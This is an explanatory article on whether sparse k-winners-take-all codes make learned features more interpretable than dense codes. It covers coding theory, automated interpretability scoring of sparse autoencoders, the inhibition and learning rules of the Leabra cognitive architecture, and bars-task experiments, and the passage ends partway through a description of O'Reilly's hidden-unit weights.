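# Do sparse k-winners-take-all codes make learned features easier to inspect than dense codes?

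## What are dense and sparse codes, and what does it mean to inspect a feature?

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units, or artificial neurons, arranged in layers. Each unit outputs one number, its activation. To compute it, the unit multiplies each activation from the layer below by a number called a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. A training procedure adjusts the weights over many examples until the network does its task well. Because no person chooses the weights, the network's builders have to find out after training what its units represent.

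A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a vertical line at one position in an image or the past tense in a sentence. A code is the pattern of activations a layer uses to represent an input. Some cognitive models, which are networks meant to imitate human thought and learning, use a rule called k-winners-take-all. This rule produces a sparse code by letting only about k of a layer's n units stay active. Whether the units of a sparse code are easier to read than those of a dense one depends a good deal on what "sparse" and "read" mean.

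### Local, sparse and dense codes

In *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, Földiák (2002) compares a local code, in which one active unit represents each item, to a computer keyboard, where each letter has its own key and typing an E uses only that key. His example of a dense code is ASCII, the standard binary numbering of characters. ASCII uses seven binary digits, and about half of them are active (1) for a typical letter. For example, E is 1000101, F is 1000110, L is 1001100 and T is 1010100.

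A sparse distributed code lies in between. Imagine a layer of twenty units, each of which detects one pen stroke at one position. The letter L activates two units, one for the left upright and one for the bottom bar. F activates three and E four. Each letter activates more than one unit but only a small share of the layer, and letters share units. For example, E, F and L all activate the unit for the left upright.

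Földiák compares the three kinds of code on several properties, among them these:

| Property | Local | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items the code can represent | very low | high | very high |
| Speed of learning | very fast | fast | slow |
| Generalization to new items | none | good | good |
| Interference between items | none | controlled | strong |
| Items it can represent at the same time | unlimited | several | one |

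The capacity entries come from counting the patterns each code allows. A local code with N units can represent at most N items. A dense code can use all 2^N on-off patterns, so seven binary digits are enough for 128 characters. A sparse code with three of its twenty units active has 1,140 possible patterns.

How much learning about one item affects another depends on how much their codes overlap. In a local code, a network can attach a sound to a letter by strengthening one connection, which takes only one trial. This changes nothing else, so nothing learned about E helps with F. In the stroke code, learning about E carries over to F because they share strokes, but it doesn't affect letters that share no strokes with E. In a dense code, nearly all items share units, so a new association disturbs the old ones, and the network usually has to train again on the whole set.

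The last row is easiest to see in ASCII. When someone presses E and F together on a keyboard, both keys are visibly down, but superimposing the ASCII patterns for the two letters gives 1000111, which is the code for G. Földiák calls items that appear this way "ghost" items.

These properties all affect how useful the code is to a brain or machine, but none of them describes how easily a person can inspect it.

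### Sparse for an input, or sparse for a unit

The word "sparse" has two meanings. Population sparseness is how few of a layer's units a single input activates. Lifetime sparseness, which Foldiak and Endres (2008) prefer to call selectivity in *Sparse coding*, is how few of all the inputs activate a single unit. K-winners-take-all directly controls only population sparseness.

If units are either on or off, the averages of the two measures over a whole layer must agree, since both count the active entries in the same table of units and inputs. Single units can still be far from the average. Suppose a rule keeps exactly two of six units active for each input. One unit might be active for every input, while the second active unit varies among the other five. Every input then has a sparse code, but the unit that is always active has no selectivity. Foldiak and Endres describe the reverse case,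 a set of perfectly correlated units. If these are silent together for most inputs and active together for a few, each unit is highly selective, but the code for those few inputs is as dense as possible. With graded activations, even the averages can differ. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development*, a modelling study of the visual cortex, calls the two measures "surprisingly poorly correlated" for some coding schemes.

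One formula serves for both. In the form in which *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* applies it to simulated motion-sensitive neurons, it reads

s = (1 − (Σr)² / (N · Σr²)) / (1 − 1/N).

For population sparseness, the r's are the activations of all N units for one input. For lifetime sparseness, they are the activations of one unit across all N inputs. The value is 0 when all the r's are equal and 1 when only one is nonzero. If each unit is either on or off and m of the N units are active, the formula simplifies to (N − m)/(N − 1).

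Neither measure guarantees that a unit has a single meaning, as a made-up layer of six units shows:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Unit 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Friday | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| trout | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| salmon | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| piano | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| violin | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

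Each input activates two units and each unit responds to two inputs, so s is 0.8 for every row and every column. Units 1, 2 and 3 are easy to label: days, fish, musical instruments. Unit 4 responds to Monday and trout. A unit like this, which responds to several unrelated features, is polysemantic. The network loses nothing by having it. Units 1 and 4 together mean Monday, units 1 and 5 together mean Friday, and every word in the table has a pattern of its own. (One reason why trained networks form such units is superposition, the storage of more features than there are units.)

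Földiák makes the same point in general terms. One can build a sparse code by assigning each item a random handful of units, or by giving each unit a meaningful property and activating the units whose properties an item has. The two codes can be equally sparse, but only the second shows in what respect two items are alike and lets an observer attach a meaning to a unit. Földiák and Endres call this second kind of code explicit. They add that its components must be at least nearly statistically independent, although independence alone does not make a code explicit.

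### Can anyone read a single unit of a distributed code?

Some theorists have held that single units in a distributed code cannot be interpreted on their own. *A theory of the brain* (Roy, 2012) collects their statements. Simon Thorpe wrote in 1995 that nobody can tell what one unit of such a code means without also checking what the others are doing. In the same year, Jeffrey Elman wrote of language-processing networks that, where representations are distributed, looking at a single hidden unit (one between the network's input and output) typically reveals nothing interpretable. If this held for every code with more than one active unit, k-winners-take-all could not make individual units interpretable unless k were 1.

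Roy's counterexample is a model of reading that James McClelland and David Rumelhart published in 1981. It has a layer of letter units beneath a layer of word units. Each word activates several letter units, and each letter unit takes part in many words, which is how textbooks define a distributed representation. Yet every letter unit has a label, and its activity means the same thing regardless of which other units are active. Roy concludes that having a separate meaning is a property of individual units, while the many-to-many pattern is a property of the model they belong to.

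In *Neural Coding Strategies and Mechanisms of Competition*, Spratling and Johnson (2004) argue that a network with one unit per letter produces a local code when it receives one letter and a distributed code when it receives two, though the network itself has not changed. They also argue that whether a unit counts as meaningful depends on which categories happen to have names, so inventing a word for whatever a unit responds to most strongly would turn a distributed code into a local one.

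That objection has some force, but some labels are still more useful than others. The third digit from the right in ASCII is on for the capitals D to G, L to O and T to W. A word coined for this set would be useful only to someone who had memorized the list, whereas a person can apply the label "left upright" to letters in an alphabet they have never seen. Thorpe's remark is true of the ASCII digit and of unit 4 in the table, but not of the stroke units, which are just as much part of a distributed code. So the number of active units isn't enough to determine whether the remark applies, and one has to look at the units themselves.

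### Three tests of inspection

Looking at a unit can mean several things, and the claims differ a lot in strength.

The weakest test is labelling, in which a person looks at the inputs that activate a unit most and finds a description that covers them. In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) applied this test to word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. In GloVe, a standard dense embedding with 300 numbers per word, one of the most active dimensions for "mathematics" had the top words "robes", "tito", "aviation", "backward" and "dioceses". When the team converted GloVe into a sparse code of 1,000 units, one of the top units for "mathematics" had "mathematical", "equations", "theory" and "quantum". The sparse unit is much easier to label, but people are good at finding a theme in a short list, and a list of top words leaves out everything else that activates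 the unit.

A harder test is whether an observer can use the label to predict when the unit will fire on inputs that weren't used to choose the label. Földiák describes how neuroscientists face this problem with cells that respond to faces. Such a cell might need a complete face, or it might respond to any two roughly collinear bars, since most faces have eyebrows. In either case, the label "face" fits the photographs the experimenter happened to show. A unit is inspectable if an observer can state its meaning from its own activity or weights and the statement passes this prediction test.

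The most demanding test of a label is whether the network uses the unit as the label implies. A label can predict a unit's activity perfectly even if the network does nothing with the unit, or does something the label leaves out. Researchers test this by setting the unit to zero or another value and checking whether the output changes as the label implies. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) did this with a unit they had labelled as a hunger concept, in a small language model trained on children's stories. The prompt was about a hungry boy looking for something to do. When they forced the unit to a strongly negative value, the probabilities of "eat", "eating" and "ate" fell sharply, and those of unrelated verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" rose. This kind of result is evidence that a label is faithful, meaning that it names what the network itself computes with.

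Labels that look good can fail both of the harder tests. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined descriptions that the language model GPT-4 had written for units of an older model, GPT-2 XL. They tested only the top 0.6 percent of units, which GPT-4 had rated as well explained. The units fired in 64 percent of the cases where the descriptions implied they would (a precision of 0.64), and the descriptions missed half of the cases in which the units fired (a recall of 0.50). When the researchers intervened on the units, they found no evidence that the units carried the described concepts through to the output.

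The tests can also fail in a different order. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, report a candidate feature in the model Gemma 2 9B. The text that activates it has no simple description, so a person who looked only at its inputs would call it unreadable, but turning it up makes the model produce words related to reputation.

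### How an automated interpretability score works

A large network has far too many units for people to label, so researchers hand the first two tests to a language model. Korznikov and colleagues use a simple version:

1. They draw 100 units at random and record which passages of text activate each one.
2. For each unit, a language model receives the passages with the highest activations and writes a short description.
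3. The model then receives the description alone, together with 20 passages that it has not yet seen. The unit is active in ten of them and silent in ten. The model sorts them into active and silent.
4. The share of correct answers is the unit's score, and the mean over the 100 units is the score of the network.

If the model sorts nine of the active and eight of the silent passages correctly, the unit scores 17/20, or 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, because the two groups are the same size, so a score of 0.6 is only 0.1 above chance. A single unit can also score well by luck. Guessing would sort 14 or more of the 20 passages correctly about six times in a hundred, so the mean over many units is better evidence than any single score.

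When the groups are unequal, researchers use balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on active and on silent passages. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading for sparse units. If a unit fires in one passage out of a thousand, always answering "silent" gives an accuracy of 99.9 percent but a balanced accuracy of 50 percent.

Sorting whole passages is called detection. In a variant called fuzzing, some tokens (words or pieces of words) are marked, and the model judges whether the marked ones fit the description. Simulation is the oldest and most expensive method. The model predicts an activation for every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true activations, so chance is 0 rather than 0.5. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) estimates that switching to detection and to openly available models cuts the cost about 150-fold. Scores from different methods can't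 be compared directly.

The choice of passages in the second step also matters. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from the top passages alone are clear and specific but miss much of what activates a unit more weakly. Testing the descriptions only on top passages cannot reveal this problem. They test on 100 passages that activate the unit, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that don't activate it.

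### Human ratings and intrusion tests

Automated scores stand in for human judgement, and Paulo and colleagues checked how well the two agree. People read a passage and a description, then graded the description from 1 (unrelated to the text) to 4 (describes the activation of the tokens). Over 81 descriptions, the rank correlation with human grades was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. These correlations are high enough for comparing large groups of units, but rather low for judging a single unit.

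Intrusion tests don't require a description of the feature. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) devised the first one in *Reading Tea Leaves* for topic models, which are programs that sort the vocabulary of a document collection into themes. They showed readers the five most probable words of a topic plus an intruder, a word that is improbable in that topic but probable in another, and asked them to find the intruder. Nearly everyone picks apple from dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow, but people can only guess when the words are car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue and Zaire, and one guess in six will be right. The topic's score is the share of readers who find the intruder. The study unexpectedly found that models that predicted new documents better often had less readable topics, so performance and readability need to be measured separately. Subramanian and colleagues later gave crowdworkers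 the same kind of test and found that sparse embeddings were much more interpretable than the dense originals.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the test to language models by applying it to sparse autoencoders, second networks trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few entries, called latents, in a large learned dictionary. The reader sees four passages that activate a latent and one that does not, with the active tokens highlighted, so chance is 20 percent. Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 latents and averaged 65 percent. They scored above 80 percent on a third of the latents and below 30 percent on one in seven. A language model's scores on the same test ranked the latents similarly, with a correlation of 0.85. They prefer this method because a person may grasp what a set of passages has in common without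 being able to put it into words. Like the automated scores, though, it does not measure use.

### How far to trust the numbers

A high score shows that a description is good only if the test is hard to pass without it. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that this condition often fails. The website Neuronpedia stores fuzzing tests for latents of the model GPT-2 small, and in 91 percent of the active passages the strongest activation is on the middle token. A rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that did the scoring reached 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the website's code, but a cruder rule that only counts them, and depends less on the reconstruction, scored 0.969. In the few cases where the shortcut and the right answer differed,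 the language models rarely took the shortcut, so it may well not have inflated the stored scores. Shuffling the descriptions among the latents is a simple way to check whether a test depends on them. In a simulation test that Chen built without the shortcut, the score was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones.

Scores also depend on testing choices unrelated to the network. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the text collection, the random draw of passages, the model that writes the descriptions and their wording. Together, these choices affected every metric more than switching between three types of sparse autoencoder did. For simulation scores on the small model Pythia-160M, the random draw accounted for 59 percent of the variance and the type of autoencoder for less than 7 percent. Detection scores were the most stable.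 Average scores were fairly stable, but the list of the ten or twenty most readable latents could change almost completely from one draw to the next.

That result means that scores from different studies are a poor basis for comparing dense and sparse networks, so the most useful experiments give both kinds of network the same test. All three types in that comparison were sparse, however, so it does not show that the same noise would hide a large gap between dense and sparse codes.

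## How does k-winners-take-all inhibition work in a cognitive network model?

The simplest kind of competition between units is winner-take-all, in which the unit with the strongest input stays active and all others in its layer become inactive, giving a local code. K-winners-take-all (kWTA) keeps about k units active instead. Some implementations keep the number of active units much closer to k than others do.

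### From one winner to k winners

*On the K-Winners-Take-All Network*, a late-1980s paper by Majani, Erlanson and Abu-Mostafa, describes a network that finds the K largest of N numbers. The network has one unit per number. Each unit's internal state starts at its number, and its output is close to +1 when the state is positive and close to −1 when it is negative. Every unit inhibits every other unit equally, and all units receive the same constant input, 2K − N.

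That constant sets the number of winners. When K outputs are at +1 and the other N − K are at −1, their sum is K − (N − K) = 2K − N. If too many units are positive, the sum exceeds this target and the surplus pushes every state down. If too few are positive, the shortfall pushes every state up.

Suppose four units start at 0.3, −0.4, 0.7 and 0.1, and K is 2. Three states are positive, so the outputs add up to about 2, while the target is 0. All the states fall, and the one that started at 0.1 crosses zero first. The sum is then 0, and the units that started at 0.3 and 0.7 remain as the winners. Majani and colleagues proved that the states never change their order and that, if the output function is steep enough, the network always settles with the K largest starting values positive. They also pointed out that one node can add up all the outputs and send the same correction to every unit,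 so the units don't need a connection for every pair.

*The Leabra Cognitive Architecture* (O'Reilly, Hazy and Herd, 2015) treats k-winners-take-all (KWTA) inhibition as a compromise between allowing only one winner and having no competition. A layer with a single winner can't show that two inputs are partly alike or combine familiar parts to represent a new one. A layer without competition can do both, but nothing pushes its units to specialize. However, KWTA is hard to analyse mathematically, since a layer with 25 of its 100 units active has about 2.4 × 10²³ possible patterns.

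### Excitation, leak and inhibition

The psychologist Randall O'Reilly introduced Leabra, a framework for modeling human cognition, in 1996. According to LibreTexts' *The Leabra Framework*, the name stands for "Learning in an Error-driven and Associative, Biologically Realistic Algorithm". O'Reilly and colleagues consider its k-winners-take-all (kWTA) rule one of its most important features, perhaps more important than its learning rule.

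Each unit in Leabra is a "point neuron", a simplified nerve cell with no spatial extent. O'Reilly (2001), in *Generalization in Interactive Networks*, gives the equations. A unit has a membrane potential V, which depends on three quantities: excitation E, a constant leak L and inhibition I. Excitation is the average, over the unit's inputs, of the sending unit's activation times the connecting weight. On a scale where excitation pulls V towards 1 and the other two pull it towards 0, V settles at

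V = E / (E + L + I).

The unit becomes active when V exceeds a threshold Θ, and its activation grows with the excess. Setting V equal to Θ and solving for I gives the inhibition that would hold the unit exactly at its threshold:

I = E(1 − Θ)/Θ − L.

For example, a unit with excitation 0.3, leak 0.1 and threshold 0.25 has a threshold inhibition of 0.3 × 3 − 0.1 = 0.8. This matches the threshold, since 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1 + 0.8) = 0.25. More strongly excited units have higher threshold inhibitions because silencing them takes more inhibition.

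### Where the inhibition is set

Leabra applies one level of inhibition, g, to the whole layer. Every unit whose threshold inhibition is above g is active, so choosing the winners comes down to choosing g. The program splits the units into the k with the highest threshold inhibitions and the rest, and then computes

g = g(k+1) + q[g(k) − g(k+1)],

where q is a number between 0 and 1 that places g between two boundary values. The two versions of the rule define these values differently.

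In the basic version, g(k) and g(k+1) are the threshold inhibitions of the kth and (k+1)th most excited units, and q is almost always 0.25. The inhibition lies between these two values, so exactly k units are above threshold. In the average-based version, g(k) is the average threshold inhibition of the top k units, g(k+1) is the average for all the others, and q is 0.6 by default.

Take a layer of six units with threshold inhibitions of 0.9, 0.8, 0.75, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, and let k be 2. The basic rule gives 0.75 + 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.75), which is 0.7625, and leaves two units active. For the average-based rule, the top two average 0.85 and the other four average 0.4625. The inhibition is therefore 0.4625 + 0.6 × 0.3875, or 0.695, which leaves four units active. With other values, the same rule can leave fewer than k:

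| Threshold inhibitions (k = 2) | Basic rule | Average-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.75, 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.7625, two active | 0.695, four active |
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.45, 0.4, 0.35, 0.3 | 0.4625, two active | 0.57, one active |

In the first row, four units receive strong excitation from the input and two receive little, so the average-based rule sets the cutoff between these groups. In the second row, only one unit stands out. In this version, k is therefore a target, and the actual number of active units depends on how excitation is spread over the layer.

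The stroke code for letters shows why this flexibility can be useful. A strict rule with k = 3 would silence one of E's four strokes and activate a unit for a stroke that L doesn't have. O'Reilly and colleagues make the general point that a flexible level of activity lets a network learn more appropriate representations than a fixed one. In his 2001 simulations, O'Reilly used the average-based rule in the hidden layer, with k set to 25 of 100 units, and the basic rule in the output layer, where the number of correct answers was always eight. With the basic rule in both layers, errors on new inputs rose from 13.8 to 23.9 percent. (Some sparse autoencoders use a strict count, called TopK.)

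Even in the basic version, a unit outside the top k can be active if it has a large bias weight, a learned constant that adds to its excitation. This happens because Leabra leaves the constant out when it computes the threshold inhibitions. O'Reilly also smooths the threshold to help learning, which gives units just below it a small activation.

The program repeats the whole calculation many times for each input. Connections between layers run in both directions, so a change in one layer alters the excitation in the next, which then alters the excitation in the first. The winners can change until the network settles.

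Whether a unit fires depends on the excitation of competing units as well as its own. Under the basic rule, the unit at 0.75 in the first row is silent, but it would be active if the unit at 0.8 were at 0.6. An observer who knows only a unit's weights and input can therefore work out its excitation, but not always whether it fires.

### How competition makes units differ

Competition affects what the units learn because a unit that loses changes its weights little or not at all. This is easiest to see in the Hebbian part of Leabra's learning rule. (Hebbian learning strengthens connections between units that are active together.) For a sending unit with activation x, a receiving unit with activation y and a weight w between them, the change is

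Δw = εy(x − w),

where ε is a small learning rate. If y is 0, the weight stays the same. If the receiving unit is active, the weight moves towards x, rising when the sender is active and falling when it is silent.

The weight stops drifting when these changes, y(x − w), sum to zero over all the inputs. Solving for w gives the sum of xy divided by the sum of y. If activations are either 0 or 1, the numerator is the number of inputs for which both units are active, and the denominator is the number for which the receiver is active. The weight is therefore the conditional probability P(x = 1 | y = 1), or how often the sender is active when the receiver is.

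In a simple example, two inputs, A and B, each activate a different sending unit and occur equally often. Two receiving units start with slightly different weights, so the first responds a little more to A and the second a little more to B. Without competition, both are active for both inputs. Each sender is active half of the time, so all four weights approach 0.5 and the receiving units become identical. LibreTexts' *Inhibitory Competition and Activity Regulation*, a textbook chapter by Leabra's developers, describes this outcome similarly: "Every neuron would end up weakly detecting everything". If only one receiving unit can win, the first wins for A, and its weights move towards 1 for A and 0 for B. That makes it more certain to win for A the next time, while the second unit comes to specialize in B.

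Hebbian weights are unusually easy to interpret because they show what tends to be present when a unit is active. Suppose a unit wins for E, F and L, and these letters occur equally often. Its weight is 1 from the left upright, 2/3 from each of the top, middle and bottom bars, and 0 from a right upright. Predicting when the unit will fire requires a different probability, that the unit is active given that a feature is present. H also has a left upright, for example, but the unit might lose to another one when the input is H. The Hebbian rule also doesn't guarantee that the inputs for which a unit wins have anything in common, and if it wins for Monday and trout, its weights are an average of the two.

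### Adding an error signal

Hebbian learning picks up whatever tends to occur together, regardless of the task. To learn a task, Leabra needs an error signal, which it gets by running the network twice on each training example. In the first phase, the network receives only the input and settles on its own answer. In the second, it receives the input and the correct answer together. The error-driven change is the difference between the products of the two units' activations:

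Δw = x⁺y⁺ − x⁻y⁻,

where the minus marks the first phase and the plus marks the second. If the sender is fully active in both phases and the receiver goes from 0.2 to 0.8, the change is +0.6. If the receiver goes from 0.8 to 0.2, the change is −0.6. If the network's own answer was already correct, the change is usually close to zero. A unit that is silent in both phases doesn't learn from the error either.

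O'Reilly multiplies the error-driven term by 0.98 and the Hebbian term by 0.02, then adds them. To keep each weight w between 0 and 1, he first multiplies an error-driven increase by 1 − w and a decrease by w. For a weight of 0.5 and a receiver that goes from 0.2 to 0.8, the error-driven part is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the Hebbian part is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The total is 0.98 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.302, which the program multiplies by a learning rate of 0.01.

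At this stage the Hebbian term hardly matters. Once the network has learned the task, the receiver is at 0.8 in both phases, so the error-driven term is zero. The Hebbian term is still 0.4 and keeps slowly changing the weights in the same direction on every trial. O'Reilly cites this persistence as one reason such a small Hebbian share is enough. He also passes the weights through an S-shaped function that raises high values and lowers low ones, because a unit that recorded every weak correlation would also record accidental ones. Because of the error term and this function, a trained Leabra weight only loosely represents a conditional probability.

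Leabra's Hebbian term also makes it harder to attribute its units' representations to kWTA alone. In O'Reilly's main test, networks with kWTA but no Hebbian term failed on nearly every new input.

Leabra's developers later merged the two terms into a single rule, XCAL, which compares the product of the two activations with a moving threshold. O'Reilly and colleagues explain that part of this threshold follows the receiving unit's long-term average activity. If that unit has been active too often, the threshold rises and its weights become more likely to fall, which discourages the unselective units that kWTA alone would allow.

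### Replacing the sort with feedforward and feedback inhibition

O'Reilly acknowledged that the kWTA rule's sorting step was biologically implausible, since the brain does not sort neurons by excitation. He defended the rule as an efficient approximation to the effect of inhibitory interneurons, the cells that dampen activity in the cortex. Later versions of Leabra drop the sort and compute inhibition from two averages, a method called FFFB, for feedforward and feedback.

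LibreTexts compares the two parts to the controls of an air conditioner. Feedback inhibition responds to how active the layer already is, like a thermostat that switches on when the room gets warm. Feedforward inhibition responds to the excitation arriving at the layer, like a control that reads the temperature outside and acts before the room heats up. Feedback alone tends to overshoot and oscillate, while too much feedforward inhibition makes the layer slow to respond. The layer's inhibition is

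g = G(ff + fb).

The feedforward part, ff, is the average excitation minus 0.1, or zero if that is negative. The feedback part, fb, moves 70 percent of the way towards half the average activation at each step. This slight lag smooths out oscillations. The inhibition is the sum of ff and fb multiplied by an overall gain, G, which is typically around 2. If the average excitation is 0.3 and the average activation stays at 0.16, then ff is 0.2, fb settles at 0.08 and the inhibition is 2 × 0.28, or 0.56.

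This equation has no k, so modellers control sparsity by adjusting G, from about 1.5 for broader activity to about 3.5 for a layer in which only one unit should be active. Typically, 10 to 20 percent of the units are active at a time. The developers chose the 0.1 offset by fitting the inhibition that their earlier kWTA equations had produced, and the documentation of emergent, the software that runs Leabra, describes the two methods as behaving very similarly. The main difference is that with FFFB, a stronger overall input activates more of the layer, whereas the old rule held activity closer to a set point.

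FFFB is also much simpler to compute. The group's newer framework, Axon, uses discrete spikes instead of Leabra's graded activations. Axon otherwise follows the same principles, according to Computational Cognitive Neuroscience's *Leabra*.

### Why modellers wanted sparse activity

The most basic reason for inhibition is to control excitation. Excitatory connections in the cortex run in both directions, so active cells excite each other. LibreTexts compares this to a microphone next to its own loudspeaker, which soon produces a squeal. Leabra's networks have the same kind of loops, so they also need inhibition to limit their activity.

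A second reason is biological. O'Reilly notes that inhibitory interneurons make up roughly 15 to 20 percent of the neurons in the cortex, and that drugs that block their effect cause activity resembling epilepsy. According to the textbook, no more than about 15 to 25 percent of the neurons in a given cortical area are active at once. A realistic model should therefore include inhibition and have a similar level of activity.

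O'Reilly's main argument is about generalization. He expected competition to help units specialize in separate parts of a task, so that the network could recombine them. In his example, a network learns to press buttons 1 and 2 for red and green lights, and buttons 1 and 3 for red and blue lights. It then receives green and blue together for the first time. A network with a separate unit for each colour correctly presses buttons 2 and 3, but one that has learned conjunctive units, which respond only to particular pairs of colours, has no useful unit for the new pair. He also argued that sparse codes suit the world because each object has only one of the many possible shapes, colours and sizes.

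Very sparse codes keep memories apart but generalize less well, because different inputs share few active units. O'Reilly and colleagues calculate that if each unit has an independent 1 percent chance of being active for any input, the chance that it is active for two given inputs is 1 in 10,000. At 25 percent activity, the chance is 1 in 16. O'Reilly and colleagues therefore use very sparse codes in their model of the hippocampus, a brain structure that stores specific events, and set activity in most of the cortex to 15 to 25 percent.

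### Was readability ever an aim?

None of these reasons concerns whether a person can understand a unit, and neither do the project's general goals. Computational Cognitive Neuroscience, the website for the textbook based on Leabra, lists three goals: a model of the brain should be computationally effective, accurate about cognition and accurate about neurobiology. *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (O'Reilly, 2026) sets three criteria for a theory of learning in the cortex: it must approximate a powerful algorithm known to scale, known neural circuits must be able to implement it, and it must explain in detail how the mechanisms work. O'Reilly and colleagues do want their theory to be easy to understand, but they mean that it should have no more mechanisms than necessary, not that a person should be able to tell what a learned unit represents.

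Inspection appears once as an explicit aim in the 2001 paper, in the design of the main task. O'Reilly built the inputs from horizontal and vertical bars, partly so that people could easily see from the trained weights whether a network had represented the individual bars. He wanted to use the weights to explain why some networks generalized better than others. The bars served this purpose for both the dense networks and those with kWTA.

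## Are the units learned by small cognitive models readable?

O'Reilly's bars task resembles one that Földiák used in 1990 for a network that learned without being given correct answers. In both tasks, a readable unit would respond to a single bar.

### Földiák's bars

Földiák's network received images of 8 by 8 pixels and had 16 units, matching the number of possible horizontal and vertical bars in such a grid. Each bar appeared independently with a probability of 1/8, so an image contained two bars on average. The network received no information about the bars beyond the images, so it had to learn them from their combinations, of which there are 65,536.

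The units learned by three rules. The connections from the pixels followed a Hebbian rule of the same form as Leabra's, which moves an active unit's weights towards the current image. Each unit also had a threshold that rose when the unit was active more often than a target rate p and fell when it was active less often. The third rule adjusted the inhibition q between each pair of units:

Δq = β(y₁y₂ − p²),

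where y₁ and y₂ are the activations of the two units and β is a learning rate. If two units are each active for a share p of the images and are independent, both are active for a share p². When they are active together more often than that, the inhibition between them grows. The rule is called anti-Hebbian because joint activity drives the units apart.

With p set to 1/8, the target is for two units to be active together for 1 image in 64. Two units that both detect the top bar would be active together for 1 image in 8, so the inhibition between them would grow until one of them changed. Units for different bars are active together for exactly 1 image in 64, so the rule doesn't increase the inhibition between them. Földiák plotted the weights after 400, 800 and 1,200 images, and by the end each unit detected a single bar.

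This kind of competition does not fix the number of active units for each image. A strict k-winners-take-all rule with k = 2, the average number of bars, would have had the same problem here as with the strokes of E and L, because only 29 percent of the images contain exactly two bars, while 39 percent contain fewer and 32 percent more.

Földiák's second task used inputs with less obvious parts. *自己組織化神経回路モデル (3)* (伊達, 2005), a set of Japanese lecture notes, gives the results. The inputs were 82 characters in a computer font, shown as often as they occur in an English text, and the network again had 16 units. After 16,000 presentations, each character activated between zero and four units, with fewer for the more frequent characters. The code kept 4.22 of the 4.34 bits of information in the input, but it had only 48 patterns for the 82 characters. For example, k, B, R and F all activated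 the same two units. Little information was lost because the characters that share a pattern are mostly rare. Still, someone who saw those two units active couldn't tell which of the four characters was present, and the task provides no obvious name for what either unit detects.

### Counting the readable units

Spratling and Johnson (2002) point out in *Pre-integration lateral inhibition enhances unsupervised learning* that Földiák did not report how reliably his network found all 16 bars. They also note that his inhibition rule works only if all the bars are equally frequent and the modeller knows that frequency beforehand.

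Their own study gives an explicit criterion for a readable unit. A network represents a bar correctly if exactly one unit has strong weights from that bar's pixels, meaning that they add up to at least twice the sum for any other bar. Suppose a unit has a weight of 1 from each of the eight pixels in the top row and 0 from all others. Its weights add up to 8 for the top row, 1 for each column (which shares one pixel with the row) and 0 for the other rows, so the unit passes. A unit with equal weights from two whole rows fails because both rows have the same sum.

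In Spratling and Johnson's network, an active unit competes by blocking its preferred pixels from exciting the other units, and the number of winners isn't fixed. They trained the network 25 times on Földiák's images. Every run ended with one unit for each bar, usually within 210 images. The network also found every bar when it had 32 units. Most of the spare units kept their starting weights, but occasionally one developed a slight preference for a combination of bars.

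If the labels are right, the units with above-average activity should be exactly those whose bars are in the image. In one trained network, this was true for all but 13 of 100,000 new images. Each of those 13 images contained seven or eight bars, most of them parallel, and the network failed on the one or two bars that crossed the others.

Noise made the bars harder to learn. With noise of variance 0.1 on every pixel, a network of 20 units found all 16 bars in every run. With a variance of 0.4, it did so in only 60 percent of runs, and the other runs usually found 15.

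This is good evidence that competition can produce units with accurate labels when the input consists of independent parts, but it isn't evidence for k-winners-take-all in particular, since neither network has a k.

### O'Reilly's four slots

O'Reilly's input had four slots, each a grid of 5 by 5 pixels. Each slot showed two of ten possible bars, five horizontal and five vertical. The output layer had one unit for every bar in every slot, 40 in all, and the network had to activate the eight units for the bars shown. The correct output for each slot depended only on the bars in that slot.

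Each slot holds one of 45 possible pairs of bars, so there are 45⁴, or about 4.1 million, possible inputs. O'Reilly trained his networks on 100 of them and tested them on 500 others. He counted an answer as wrong if even one of the 40 output units was on the wrong side of 0.5. For each type of network, he trained ten copies from different random starting weights and averaged their best test results.

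All the networks in the main comparison had 100 hidden units. A feedforward network trained by backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting weights to reduce errors, got 40 percent of the new patterns wrong. An interactive network, in which the output layer also sends activation back to the hidden layer, got about 90 percent wrong. It used Leabra's error-driven rule but had no competition and no Hebbian term. Leabra, with k set to 25, got 13.8 percent wrong, and the best of its ten copies missed 4 of the 500 patterns.

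These differences would be smaller if each slot were scored separately. If errors in the four slots were independent, Leabra would get each slot right about 96 percent of the time, the feedforward network 88 percent and the interactive network 56 percent.

### What the weights looked like

O'Reilly shows the weights of a typical hidden unit from the interactive network and from Leabra. The interactive network's unit has positive and negative weights scattered over several slots in both the input and the output, so no short description covers them. He reports that the feedforward network's units also took part in several slots.

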